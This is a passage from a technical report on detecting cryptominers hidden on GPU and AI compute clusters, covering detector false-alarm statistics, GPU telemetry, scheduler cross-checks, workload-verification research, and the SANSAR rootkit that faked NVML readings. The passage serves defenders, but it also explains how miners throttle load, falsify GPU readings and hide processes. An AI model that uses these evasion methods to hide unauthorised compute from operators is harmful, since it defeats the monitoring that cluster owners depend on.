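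This experiment didn't include hardware performance counters, so it is less certain that detectors using them would still catch a throttled miner. A slower miner completes fewer instructions per second, which would change many of the statistics that Gangwal and colleagues used. A detector could instead rely on ratios, such as cache misses per instruction, which should change less. The attacker could respond by adding unrelated work, but this would further reduce the number of hashes computed.

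### Why test scores can mislead

*eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026), a review of security research, reports accuracies of 99.75% and 98.39% for two other detectors that use system calls to find miners in containers. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, so on a cluster with two miners among 10,000 jobs, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.98% accurate.

Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, measured how far such scores can mislead. They knew of no public dataset of mining in the cloud, so they used two datasets of other attacks, one from smart devices and one from computer networks. The results therefore concern testing methods rather than how well anyone can detect mining.

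On the smart-device data, several classifiers had an F1 of about 0.97 when averaged over all events, almost all of which were normal. For attacks alone, the F1 was only 0.59, and about 57% of the alarms were false. An earlier version scored 0.999 for attacks, mostly because it used the timestamp. The attacks took place in blocks of time, so the classifier could identify them by when they happened.

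Chakravorty and Elsayed used the network data to test classifiers on new kinds of attack. When they split the original data at random, so that the classifiers had seen every kind of attack in training, accuracy was above 99.5%. On the official test set, which includes unfamiliar attacks, the same classifiers scored 77% to 80% and missed some of the new kinds entirely. CryptoGuard was not tested on unfamiliar miners, and it is quite possible that its accuracy would fall similarly on them.

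### False alarms on a busy cluster

Even a detector that keeps its test scores can be useless if miners are rare. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is correct:

$$P(\text{miner} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of jobs that are miners, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false positive rate, the share of legitimate jobs that the detector flags.

Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs a day and two of them are miners, so $p$ is 0.0002. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) reported 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate in a small test of GPU-load readings. A detector with those rates would catch an average of 1.6 miners a day on this cluster and flag about 2,000 of the 9,998 legitimate jobs. An administrator would have to check about 1,250 alarms for each miner found.

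| Recall | False positive rate | Miners caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1.6 | 2,000 | 0.08% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 10 | 16% |
| 95% | 0.02% | 1.9 | 2 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.001% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 95% |

The improvement in the second row comes almost entirely from the lower false positive rate. Raising recall from 80% to 95% catches one more miner about every three days, while lowering the false positive rate from 20% to 0.1% removes 1,990 false alarms a day.

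The false-alarm rate a cluster can tolerate depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person checks each one, 0.1% is probably tolerable, since ten alarms at 15 minutes each take two and a half hours a day. A detector that kills jobs automatically needs a far lower rate, because at 0.1% it would kill ten legitimate jobs a day, compared with one every ten days at 0.001%. Two miners a day is also a pessimistic assumption for most clusters. With two a year, a detector at 0.1% would raise about 3,650 false alarms a year to find them.

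CryptoGuard doesn't yet reach these rates. With a 30-second window, the better version of its second classifier mislabelled about 0.6% of benign samples as miners, which would produce about 60 false alarms if it checked each of the 10,000 jobs once. The first classifier would prevent some of these by clearing most hosts, though it wrongly flagged 1% to 6% of clean hosts, depending on the settings.

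Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse. A job that runs all day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so an error rate of 0.1% per window would produce nearly three false alarms. A detector can wait for several suspicious windows in a row before raising an alarm, but this helps less if a harmless job looks suspicious in every window. Also requiring a different kind of evidence, such as a program file in a temporary directory, should help more.

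An owner also needs a lot of data to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. As a rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alarms in $n$ independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about $3/n$. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 legitimate jobs with no false alarms. Gangwal and colleagues had 550 non-mining samples on each laptop, which could support a limit of about 0.5% if they were independent, but they were repeats of only 11 tasks. A cluster owner can get better data by running the detector silently for a few weeks and checking what it flags.

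### When the miner moves to the GPU

CryptoGuard's test included no GPU miner, and Gangwal and colleagues left GPU mining to future work. Neither method will probably be easy to apply to GPU miners, because the GPU does the hashing and the CPU does little. A GPU miner needs system calls to set up the chip, read its settings and communicate with the pool, but once running it can hash for long periods while making very few.

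A miner's system calls may not stand out. CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, has a setting that makes a program yield the processor while it waits for the GPU. A legitimate job that uses this setting could make many sched_yield calls, which CryptoGuard associates with XMRig.

In *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs*, Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth (2023) used CPU counters to detect mining on CPUs with 96% accuracy, but their method failed when the miner moved to the GPU. Adding readings from the GPU raised the detection rate to 99.86%. They designed the method for consumer processors, and mining stands out much less from normal work on a data-centre node that trains AI models all day.

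## GPU utilisation, power and other readings

A GPU miner does nearly all its work on the GPU, so the most direct evidence of mining comes from the GPU's own sensors and counters. Nvidia's NVML software library reads these for the GPUs in a server, and its DCGM tool collects the readings across a cluster. The readings show how hard each part of the chip is working, but they don't identify a miner, so the owner has to judge whether they fit the job that should be running.

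### What the readings measure

A GPU contains many copies of the same compute unit, which Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor (SM). The A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, has 108. Most of the arithmetic in AI models runs on each SM's tensor cores, which are circuits built to multiply matrices. The definitions of utilisation, activity and traffic below come from two pages of Nvidia's documentation, *nvmlUtilization_t* and *Profiling*.

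| Reading | What it measures |
|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of the sampling period in which at least one program was running on the GPU |
| SM activity | Share of time in which an SM had work assigned to it, averaged over all SMs |
| Tensor activity | Share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active |
| Memory bandwidth use | Share of clock cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's memory (about 80% is the most a program can reach) |
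| NVLink traffic | Bytes per second over the direct links between GPUs |
| PCIe traffic | Bytes per second between the GPU and the rest of the server |
| Memory used | Amount of GPU memory that programs have reserved, whether or not they are using it |
| Power | Electricity the GPU is drawing, in watts |
| Temperature | Heat of the chip, which follows power after a delay and also depends on the cooling |

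All the activity readings are averages. NVML averages utilisation over a sixth of a second to a second, depending on the GPU. DCGM reports once a second by default and at most ten times a second. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer part of NVML that calculates averages from counters that run continuously, so the averages include even very short bursts of work. Its samples must still be at least a tenth of a second apart, and an average doesn't show what happened within the interval.

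Gaps in the readings can have a harmless cause. DCGM needs some of the same counters as the tools programmers use to find out why code is slow, so an administrator may pause DCGM while someone uses one of those tools. The activity readings then come back blank for every GPU that the same DCGM service monitors, not just the programmer's. A miner could run unnoticed during the pause, so it is worth recording who asked for the pause and when it ended.

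### Why 100% utilisation can mean a nearly idle chip

GPU utilisation is the reading most people look at first, and it is easy to misread. Suppose a small program keeps one of an A100's 108 SMs busy and leaves the other 107 idle. GPU utilisation is 100%, because a program is always running. SM activity is

$$\frac{1}{108} \times 100\% \approx 0.9\%$$

SM activity is the better guide to how much of the chip is in use, but it doesn't distinguish a program that uses a fifth of the SMs all the time from one that uses all of them a fifth of the time. Both score 20%. An SM also counts as active while its work is only waiting for data, so NVIDIA treats 80% SM activity as necessary but not sufficient for using the chip well. The dashboard at the Kempner Institute, an AI research institute, bases its "Real Utilization" figure mainly on SM activity and also takes tensor activity into account, according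 to the institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*.

A light job can bring GPU utilisation to 100% on its own, so the reading won't change if a miner then starts on the same GPU. But SM activity and power should both rise, which gives an owner who records them a chance of noticing the miner.

### What training, inference and mining look like

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions for a batch of data, a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, and an optimiser update, which makes the changes. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current flowing into a single H200 and found that the update stood out most, as a drop in power. The drop probably occurs because the update moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic.

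A job that uses several GPUs also has to combine their results at each step, and the tensor cores do little during this time. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) puts computation at 55% to 80% of each cycle. Training also pauses from time to time to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model that the job can restart from after a failure.

These dips vary widely in depth. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025), which includes measurements from training a small version of GPT-2, reports that power drops to 60% to 70% of its peak between batches and almost to idle at checkpoints. *EasyRider* (2026) describes large clusters that lose 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, both at the end of a step and at checkpoints. A detector calibrated to a single dip size would therefore flag many legitimate training jobs.

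Some operators also fill in the dips, because large swings in power strain electrical equipment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that runs extra work on the GPUs when training power is about to drop. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) proposes filling the gaps with inference jobs that can wait. Either method makes a cluster's power use flatter and more like that of mining. The extra work in the first method also resembles mining because it keeps the chip busy computing results that nobody needs.

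Inference load follows demand, so a chatbot's GPUs are busiest when its users are awake. GPU readings differ between the two phases of inference. Processing the user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic and keeps the tensor cores busy. Generating the answer is limited by memory bandwidth, because it mostly consists of fetching the model's parameters from memory. A model too big for one GPU also produces NVLink traffic whenever it is answering a request.

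Classic mining, which uses hash functions and similar puzzles, has no training steps or user requests, and its GPUs don't need to exchange data. The arithmetic isn't matrix multiplication, so the tensor cores should be idle. Memory traffic depends on the coin, because some puzzles are designed to use memory heavily.

The table marks the entries that rest on published measurements. The others are inferences from how each kind of work operates.

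| | Training | Inference | Classic mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load over time | Rises and dips at each step (measured) | Follows demand (inferred) | Flat, at about 92% on one desktop card (measured) |
| Pauses | Almost idle at checkpoints (measured) | When there are no requests (inferred) | None, unless the attacker adds them (inferred) |
| Tensor cores | Busy, with dips during updates and exchanges (inferred) | Busy with prompts, less so with answers (inferred) | Idle (inferred) |
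| Memory bandwidth | Varies within each step (inferred) | High while generating answers (inferred) | Depends on the coin (inferred) |
| NVLink traffic | Bursts at each step if the job uses several GPUs (inferred) | Only if the model is split between GPUs (inferred) | None (inferred) |

The mining column has the weakest evidence. Its only measured entry comes from a consumer graphics card in a Windows PC, and a data-centre GPU with far more memory and faster cooling may behave differently. The claim that the tensor cores are idle is fairly safe for older coins because it follows closely from the arithmetic used to mine them.

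### Comparing the readings with the scheduler's records

An owner can find many hijacked GPUs, without knowing what mining looks like, by comparing each GPU's load with the scheduler's record of which job has that GPU and for how long. Any load that doesn't match the record needs an explanation.

The simplest check is for load on a GPU that no job has reserved. It should draw close to idle power, so even a miner running at a fifth of full speed would stand out. This should catch an intruder who breaks into a node through a model server or a stolen SSH key and starts a miner directly. Hardware tests and researchers who log in to a node without going through the scheduler also put load on unreserved GPUs. Administrators can set the alarm system in advance to ignore the tests, but they will probably want alerts about the researchers.

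A miner can also share a GPU that somebody else has reserved. The owner can detect this by checking that every process the driver lists on the GPU belongs to the scheduled job. NVIDIA's *Feature Overview* shows that DCGM's record of a process includes a count of other processes that used the GPU at the same time. The owner should look for the presence of an unknown process rather than how much of the GPU it appears to use. A reply in *Questions on per-process GPU utilization*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, warns that utilisation figures for individual processes are "not accurate".

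Load that continues after a job ends is another sign of hijacking. A site can set up its scheduler to notify DCGM when each job starts and stops, and DCGM then totals the job's energy, power and memory use. Another reading five minutes later shows whether the GPU has gone idle. Crashed jobs often leave a process behind, but it usually only holds memory, whereas a miner keeps drawing power.

None of these checks finds a miner submitted as a scheduled job, which is how an insider or a thief using a researcher's account would run it. Ray causes a similar problem when it runs on Kubernetes, because Kubernetes may show only a Ray cluster that is entitled to its GPUs. In that setup, the ShadowRay attackers' mining jobs would have run on GPUs already reserved for Ray.

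In these cases the owner can compare a job's current readings with its past ones. This requires grouping the readings by job, which some cluster software does automatically. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* describes how Run:ai, the company's scheduling software, totals SM activity, tensor activity and memory traffic for each GPU, pod, node and workload.

### A job that stops looking like itself

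Suppose a researcher trains a similar model every night on eight GPUs, and the owner has readings from 30 earlier runs. One night a thief uses the researcher's account to submit a classic miner under the usual job name. The owner measures how unusual each reading is by

$$z = \frac{\text{tonight's reading} - \text{average of earlier runs}}{\text{standard deviation of earlier runs}}$$

The standard deviation measures how much the reading normally varies from night to night. A $z$ near zero is ordinary. The owner has set an alarm for any $z$ above 4 or below −4.

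| Average per GPU | Earlier runs | Standard deviation | Tonight | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | 97% | 2 points | 100% | +1.5 |
| Power | 370 W | 20 W | 390 W | +1.0 |
| Tensor activity | 42% | 4 points | 0% | −10.5 |
| NVLink traffic | 90 GB/s | 12 GB/s | 0 GB/s | −7.5 |

GPU utilisation and power draw look normal while the miner is running, so an owner who recorded only those two readings would miss it. Tensor activity and NVLink traffic both trigger an alert.

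The same rule would send the owner a false alarm if the researcher improved the code and tensor activity rose to 60%, a $z$ of +4.5. Requiring two unusual readings would prevent that alarm and still catch this miner. But research jobs change constantly, and many run only once, so they have no history to compare with. The method suits jobs that hardly change, such as a model server or a nightly retraining run.

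### Tanana's decision tree

Tanana tested an early detector based on GPU readings in 2024. The paper's abstract describes a test in a virtual machine, but according to the main text, Tanana used an ordinary Windows 11 PC with a GTX 3060, a gaming card with 12 GB of memory, because virtual machines gave poor GPU performance. For the same reason, Tanana did not use live malware and instead ran XMRig, which can mine on GPUs as well as CPUs, with settings meant to imitate real attacks.

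Tanana began with three XMRig setups and three demanding legitimate programs: the 3D design program Blender, the game Elden Ring and FurMark, which tests graphics cards by pushing them to their limits. The miners differed from the other programs in a few ways:

- They kept the GPU busy, at about 92% on average and never below 85%.
- Their load was steady, with a deviation below 3.1. The design program and the game scored 4.7 or more.
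- They filled at least 96% of the GPU's memory, while the legitimate programs averaged less than 79%.
- They used a nearly constant 3.1 to 4.2 GB of the computer's main memory.

FurMark's load was as high and steady as a miner's, and only the memory readings showed that it was legitimate. Tanana left out temperature and fan speed, which an earlier GPU detector had used, because they depend on factors such as room temperature.

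Tanana turned these differences into a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, and tested it on new examples. The tree detected 8 of 10 miner setups and raised a false alarm on one of five legitimate programs, another benchmark called PassMark. The earlier false-alarm calculation used these rates of 80% and 20%. Neither rate is precise, because there were so few examples. One false alarm in five is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 70%.

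The rules would also need reworking for a data centre. Many model servers reserve most of a GPU's memory when they start and keep it, as the miners in Tanana's study did. A long training job can look steady too if each reading is an average over several training steps. The study's legitimate programs included no AI work, and the paper doesn't establish whether the method could find a miner on a GPU that was also training a model.

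### Research on verifying AI work

Much of the 2026 research on recognising GPU workloads is meant to help inspectors check compliance if governments agree to limit the training of powerful AI models. The inspectors would need to check what a data centre's GPUs were doing without reading the owner's code or data. A cluster owner looking for miners has a similar problem, but the inspectors would mostly be looking for hidden training, which a cluster owner normally allows.

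In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine NVML readings taken once a second. They made about 1,400 recordings on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The recordings covered training, inference and other work, including 36 cryptocurrency mining runs. For each window of 5 to 60 seconds, they calculated 166 statistics, such as average power and whether power rose and fell regularly, and gave them to a random forest.

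With 30-second windows, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It correctly identified 98.9% of training and misclassified 3.06% of other work as training. A classifier built on data from eight GPU models was over 99% accurate on undisguised work on the ninth, much better than the CPU detectors whose profiles failed on a different processor. A classifier built on data from only one GPU model did much worse, particularly when that model was a consumer card and the test was on a data-centre chip.

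Rahman and Tajdari needed patterns over time to distinguish training from other workloads. When they looked only at how much arithmetic a program does for each byte it fetches from memory, and not at how this changed, 101 of 286 setups that weren't training fell in the same range as training.

The classifier groups mining with inference as "not training", so the 98.2% isn't a detection rate for miners. The classifier would still help with jobs that users describe as training, since it should usually label a miner among them "not training". It would also mislabel about one genuine training sample in 90, so the owner would want several suspicious windows before investigating. The label doesn't help with jobs described as inference, because genuine inference gets it too.

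Gargiulo and Kulp classified GPU work as training, inference or non-AI. They clamped a probe around the H200's power cable and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data. None of the non-AI programs was a miner, but four only multiplied matrices, and one of those used the same 8-bit integers as Pearl mining. So it may be possible to distinguish bare matrix multiplication from a real AI model. The test made this easier, though, because every program ran continuously for the whole recording and the only inference was processing prompts.

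The approach closest to what a cluster owner needs comes from Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson's detector learns only what the permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so nobody has to supply an example of a miner. It works as follows:

1. The inspector records the GPU's current during each kind of permitted work. In the test these were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.
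2. An isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for unusual data, learns from these recordings.
3. More recordings of permitted work set a threshold for how unusual a five-second window has to be before the detector flags it.
4. An alarm starts when the detector flags three out of five consecutive windows, and ends after five normal ones in a row.

Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training among permitted inference, and the detector found all of them, typically within three seconds. It also raised an alarm 99.8% of the time during non-AI work, which included matrix multiplication. A conventional classifier that Kimpson trained to detect hidden training correctly raised no alarm on that work, since it wasn't training, but a cluster owner would want to be alerted to it.

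The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the GPU was idle for most of that time. It spent less than half an hour generating text, which is too little to rule out several false alarms an hour during that kind of work.

The detector's weak point is its recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the detector flagged all of it. Recordings from a few minutes of one day were also unreliable, and a simpler version of the check that used them flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. More worryingly, unwanted work in the recordings could make the detector miss work it should flag. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold made it miss one of the disguised training runs completely, with no extra false alarms to reveal the problem. A miner already running when the owner recorded "normal" behaviour could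 have the same effect.

Kimpson recommends regularly testing the detector with work it should flag. An owner could run a harmless imitation of a miner. The imitation should be hard to spot, because the blinded detector in Kimpson's test still caught undisguised training.

These experiments used one GPU and one small model. A server that runs a single model all day is a realistic place to try the method, but nobody could record everything that hundreds of users might do on a research cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for training in the power use of a whole data centre, which is too coarse a measure for detecting most hijacking. Eight GPUs at 400 watts each draw 3.2 kilowatts, or about 0.003% of the power of a 100-megawatt site.

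### Miners that hold their load down

The two setups that escaped Tanana's detector varied their GPU load between 60% and 90%, so they did not match its rule about steady load. This cost the miner perhaps a quarter of the income it would have earned at full load. A detector trained on miners with varying load might recognise the pattern, but an attacker can change the pattern again, and Tanana expects real attackers to find other tricks.

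Limiting a miner's load works less well against checks based on the scheduler's records. Even at 20% load, the miner is using a GPU that nobody has reserved, and its process belongs to no job. The attacker does better by hiding the miner inside permitted work. Model servers are well suited to this because many of them use little of their GPUs' capacity in normal service. If a server's average SM activity rises from 30% to 45%, the owner may well assume it has more users.

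If GPU load rises by half while the number and length of requests stay the same, something else is using the GPU. A miner that runs at a constant rate also keeps the GPU busy overnight, when a quiet server should be nearly idle. The miner could avoid this by scaling its work with the number of requests, but it would then earn very little at night, when the most capacity is free.

In one set of Kimpson's recordings, hidden training ran alongside permitted inference and took about a quarter, a half or three quarters of the GPU's time. The detector flagged every window. Detection was hardest when neither program paused and the GPU's driver divided the time between them. The lowest score in that case was only just above the alarm threshold, and a miner taking 5% of the GPU might well score below it.

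### When mining uses the tensor cores

The clearest difference in the comparison of workloads was that classic miners leave the tensor cores idle. Pearl removes this difference because its puzzle is matrix multiplication. MiningBoard's guide *How to Mine Pearl Coin* says that the speed of a card's tensor cores matters most. A mining guide is a weak source, but the claim is consistent with Pearl's use of matrix multiplication. DCGM's tensor reading covers both integer and floating-point multiplication.

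One of Nvidia's test programs makes an A100 multiply matrices continuously. In its sample output, the tensor cores are active about 93% of the time and memory traffic stays at zero. A Pearl miner's tensor activity is probably lower because it also does other work, such as hashing and generating noise.

*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* reports readings taken while mining Pearl on an Nvidia RTX 3090 and an AMD MI300X, a data-centre chip. Compute utilisation was 95% to 100%, memory bandwidth use was below 30%, and 2.7 to 3.7 GB of GPU memory was in use. The paper gives the expected requirements of a language model as 16 to 40 GB of memory and much more memory bandwidth. It concludes that rental companies can still identify miners by their constant high load and low data traffic.

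That is probably true of today's miners, which have no reason to hide on a rented machine. On a hijacked machine, a miner could change the memory reading most easily, because a program can reserve memory without using it. Fixed rules also go out of date quickly. Tanana's tree relied on miners filling at least 96% of the GPU's memory, but a Pearl miner would use less than 3% of the 141 GB on an H200.

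Comparing a job with its own history still helps. If the thief in the earlier example had mined Pearl, tensor activity might have been 85% instead of 0%, giving a $z$ of about +11, which would also set off the alarm. If the thief then slowed the miner until tensor activity matched the usual 42%, the missing NVLink traffic would still reveal the miner. But many jobs use only one GPU and never have NVLink traffic. A slowed Pearl miner posing as one of those could closely match the usual averages, so the owner would have to look for the missing training steps instead.

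Mining that is also real AI work, as Komargodski and colleagues intended, would be the hardest to detect. In principle, an intruder could alter a victim's AI software so that it mined as it ran. The victim's job would still finish, the tensor cores would do their usual work, and the only changes on the GPU might be a slight slowdown and some extra hashing. None of the hijackings described earlier worked this way. If one did, the GPU would show no unreserved load, no unknown process and no activity after the job ended. The owner would have to find the altered software or notice it sending results to a mining pool.

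## False readings and independent measurement

A GPU reading passes through several programs before an administrator sees it. Most of them run on the same node as the jobs, so an intruder who controls the node can change the numbers. In late October 2026, attackers did this with malware that made Nvidia's own monitoring tool report mining GPUs as idle. To find such a miner, an administrator needs a measurement the intruder can't alter, such as the power entering the server.

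### From the chip to the dashboard

On a typical cluster, a power reading takes this route:

1. Sensors on the GPU's circuit board measure the power.
2. Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the kernel, reads the sensors.
3. A monitoring program loads NVML, a library file on the node, and NVML asks the driver for the figure. Nvidia's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, works this way, and DCGM gets many of its readings from NVML too.
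4. DCGM Exporter, a small web server on the node, publishes the figures.
5. A database on another machine, often one called Prometheus, collects them at regular intervals.
6. A dashboard plots what is in the database.

The reading can go missing or become false at any of these stages.

| Stage | What can go wrong by accident | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and counters | Another tool is using the counters, or an average hides a short burst | Alter the GPU's firmware, which is difficult |
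| Driver | It hangs and returns nothing | Change its answers with a kernel rootkit |
| NVML | It no longer matches the driver after an update, and returns an error | Put a version in its place that returns false figures |
| DCGM Exporter | Somebody has left a reading out of its settings | Stop it or crash it |
| Database | A network fault leaves a gap | Delete records or add false ones, with a stolen password |
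| Dashboard | It counts only one framework's jobs | Change what it plots, with a stolen administrator account |

The accident in the last row is easy to mistake for an attack. A framework such as Ray keeps its own record of which GPUs it has assigned to its jobs. A dashboard that relies on that record can show 0% while a program started outside the framework is using the whole GPU. Lumelsky and Elbaz explain the 0% reading in ShadowRay 2.0 this way. The driver's figure covers every process on the GPU, so an administrator can usually find the actual usage by running nvidia-smi on the node. That check fails if someone has tampered with NVML.

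### SANSAR

The malware that did so is called SANSAR. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports findings that the security company Elastic published in November. Elastic tracks the attackers as REF3364.

The attackers got in through an exposed Ray job agent, the part of Ray that accepts jobs on a node. They first submitted jobs that ran nvidia-smi and sent the list of GPUs to an outside server. Another job opened a remote command session, which they used to add their own SSH key to the account. They then gained root access and installed a kernel rootkit, a program that changes the kernel to hide chosen processes and files.

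The rootkit was a kernel module named "acpi_thermal_mgr", which sounds like part of the system's temperature control. The attackers built it with DKMS, a standard Linux tool that rebuilds extra modules when the kernel changes. Many GPU nodes already have DKMS because administrators use it to install Nvidia's driver. The attackers also put the module and its loader in the boot image, the small temporary file system that Linux uses while starting, so the rootkit could load again after a restart.

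The rootkit hid processes, directories and network connections. A modified NVML library dealt with the GPU readings:

| Reading | What the altered library returned |
|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | 0% |
| Temperature | A random value from 36 to 46 °C |
| Power | A random value from 100 to 200 watts |
| List of processes | The real list with some entries removed |

The SANSAR program received commands over Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, and kept the false readings in place. It started and stopped two miners, XMRig for the CPUs and SRBMiner-MULTI for the GPUs. It could also open command sessions and flood a chosen address with connection requests, and it shut itself down if it detected a debugger. A separate backdoor looked up its control server's address in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, so blocking one server would not have shut the attackers out for long.

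The false figures are plausible for an idle data-centre GPU. They defeat the simplest check in the previous section, which looks for load on GPUs that no job has reserved. They would also mislead trained detectors. SANSAR falsified three of the five inputs to the detector that Pott and colleagues built. According to Tanana, those inputs were fan speed, temperature, power, memory use and GPU utilisation, all from Nvidia's monitoring tool.

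The disguise has weaknesses, though. A researcher whose training job shows 0% utilisation will probably ask why. The power range is also wrong for some cards, such as the T4, which is commonly used for running models and could not draw 150 watts because its limit is 70. A real GPU warms and cools gradually, but if the library picks a new random temperature for each request, the readings will jump by several degrees and back within seconds. A defender could set an alarm for such jumps, but an attacker could avoid triggering it by making the false values change smoothly.

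### How rootkits hide a miner

SANSAR combined two kinds of rootkit. *Unmasking the unseen* (Groenewoud and Sprooten, 2025) describes both, along with a newer kind that uses eBPF, a Linux feature that many security sensors also use.

One kind works through a shared library, a file of common functions that many programs load. The altered library filters the results before they reach the program. SANSAR's version of NVML worked this way, as did a rootkit in a 2026 campaign against ComfyUI, a program for generating images. The campaign's malware mined Monero and Conflux, a coin mined on GPUs. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) reports that the malware also added a fake "GPU Performance Monitor" component, which downloaded it again every six hours.

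A library rootkit affects only programs that load the altered library. A defender can bypass it with a tool that has its own clean copies of the functions it needs. For SANSAR's GPU readings, the tool would need a clean copy of NVML that matches the installed driver. If the attackers had changed only the library, this copy would still have received the correct figures from the driver.

A kernel rootkit is harder to bypass because every program relies on the kernel for information about the system. When an administrator lists the running processes, the rootkit removes the miner from the list before the listing program receives it. The miner still has to run, however, so traces of it remain elsewhere in the kernel. Some tools look for these traces by testing every possible process ID and comparing the results with the list. This catches a rootkit that filters the list but not lookups of individual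 process IDs.

Looking for a known rootkit file is less reliable. Elastic Security Labs (2026) found that such scans often miss files with even trivial changes, and recommends looking at behaviour. In the SANSAR case, before the rootkit was in place, someone submitted Ray jobs that did nothing but list GPUs. They also added an SSH key, built a kernel module and changed the boot image. A sensor already sending records to another machine could have kept evidence of all four actions.

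### Cutting off the readings

An attacker can also stop the readings altogether. A flaw in DCGM Exporter, CVE-2026-47483, made this possible without logging in. NVIDIA published a security bulletin about the flaw on 28 July 2026. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reported in October on the security company Lava's research into it.

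The exporter includes pages that help programmers find out why it is slow. Some keep a request open for as long as the requester asks, and each open request uses memory. Too many open requests at once could use up the exporter's memory and crash it. Lava first assumed that owners had exposed these pages by mistake, then found them in NVIDIA's official, unmodified version.

In four scans between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers with the exporter open to the internet, reporting on over 12,000 GPUs. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations, and none required a password. About a quarter of them, roughly 500, also exposed the vulnerable pages.

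OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) lists the flaw as having a high impact on availability and none on integrity, which means an attacker can stop the owner from seeing readings but can't falsify them. It listed no known attacks when NVIDIA published the flaw, and AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the patch to the same day.

Updating the exporter prevents the crash, but an exporter that anyone can read still helps a hijacker, because it shows the exact model of every GPU and how busy each one is. The SANSAR attackers had to break in to get their list of GPUs. With an open exporter, they would have had that list beforehand, along with the hours when the GPUs were idle. Allowing only the monitoring database to connect to the exporter prevents this.

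Owners should also treat missing readings as a warning. Prometheus records when it fails to collect from a node, so an alert for this is simple to set up. Some dashboards draw a gap as zero, which looks like an idle GPU.

AMD has had a similar problem to Nvidia's. It found that its exporter could let a remote attacker change a GPU's configuration without logging in. The flaw affected only one way of installing the software, and AMD considers the practical risk much lower in data centres protected by firewalls.

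### Checking the software

An owner who suspects false readings can check whether somebody has altered the software that produces them. The simplest way is to compare the hash of the NVML file with the hash of the file Nvidia supplied, because any change to the file changes its hash.

The check has to cover the file that the monitoring program loads. SANSAR's library was a wrapper between the program and the real functions, so a genuine copy of NVML could still be on the disk and pass the test. The check also assumes that the node returns the true contents of its files. A kernel rootkit could show the original file to anyone who reads it and use the altered one for everything else. It is safer to copy the disk and examine it from another machine.

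If the node is a virtual machine, the owner or cloud provider may be able to inspect its memory from outside. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can read a machine's memory without relying on its kernel. A scanner finds the kernel's records of processes and modules in that memory and compares them with the lists the machine reports, which reveals a hidden miner if it appears in memory but not in those lists.

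Scanning from the hypervisor works only if the intruder hasn't reached it and the scanner is built for the exact way that version of the kernel arranges its records. Many GPU clusters run without virtual machines to get the most from the hardware, so they have no hypervisor to scan from. Confidential computing also prevents the scanner from reading the records, because it encrypts a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the provider.

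Measured boot looks for changes to the software that starts the node. Each component computes the hash of the next one before running it, and a security chip called a TPM adds that hash to a running total:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,||\, H(\text{component}))$$

$H$ is a hash function and $R$ is a value stored in the chip. Software can add to $R$ but can't set it to a chosen value. The TPM signs $R$, and another machine compares it with the value the owner expects.

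SANSAR changed the boot image, so the total should have changed after the next restart if the node measures that image. The check has three drawbacks on a GPU cluster. A node may run for months between restarts. Ordinary updates also change the boot image, so the owner has to keep the expected values up to date. NVML loads after the node has started, so replacing only that library would not change the total.

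Secure Boot, a related feature, refuses to start software without an approved signature, but it can still accept flawed software signed years ago. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (October 2026) described attackers with administrator access who used such software to bypass Secure Boot on Windows machines whose owners had not revoked the old approvals. Secure Boot can also make Linux reject unsigned kernel modules. But some nodes that build Nvidia's driver locally keep a signing key on the same machine, and an intruder with root access could use that key to sign a rootkit.

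### Comparing reported power with measured power

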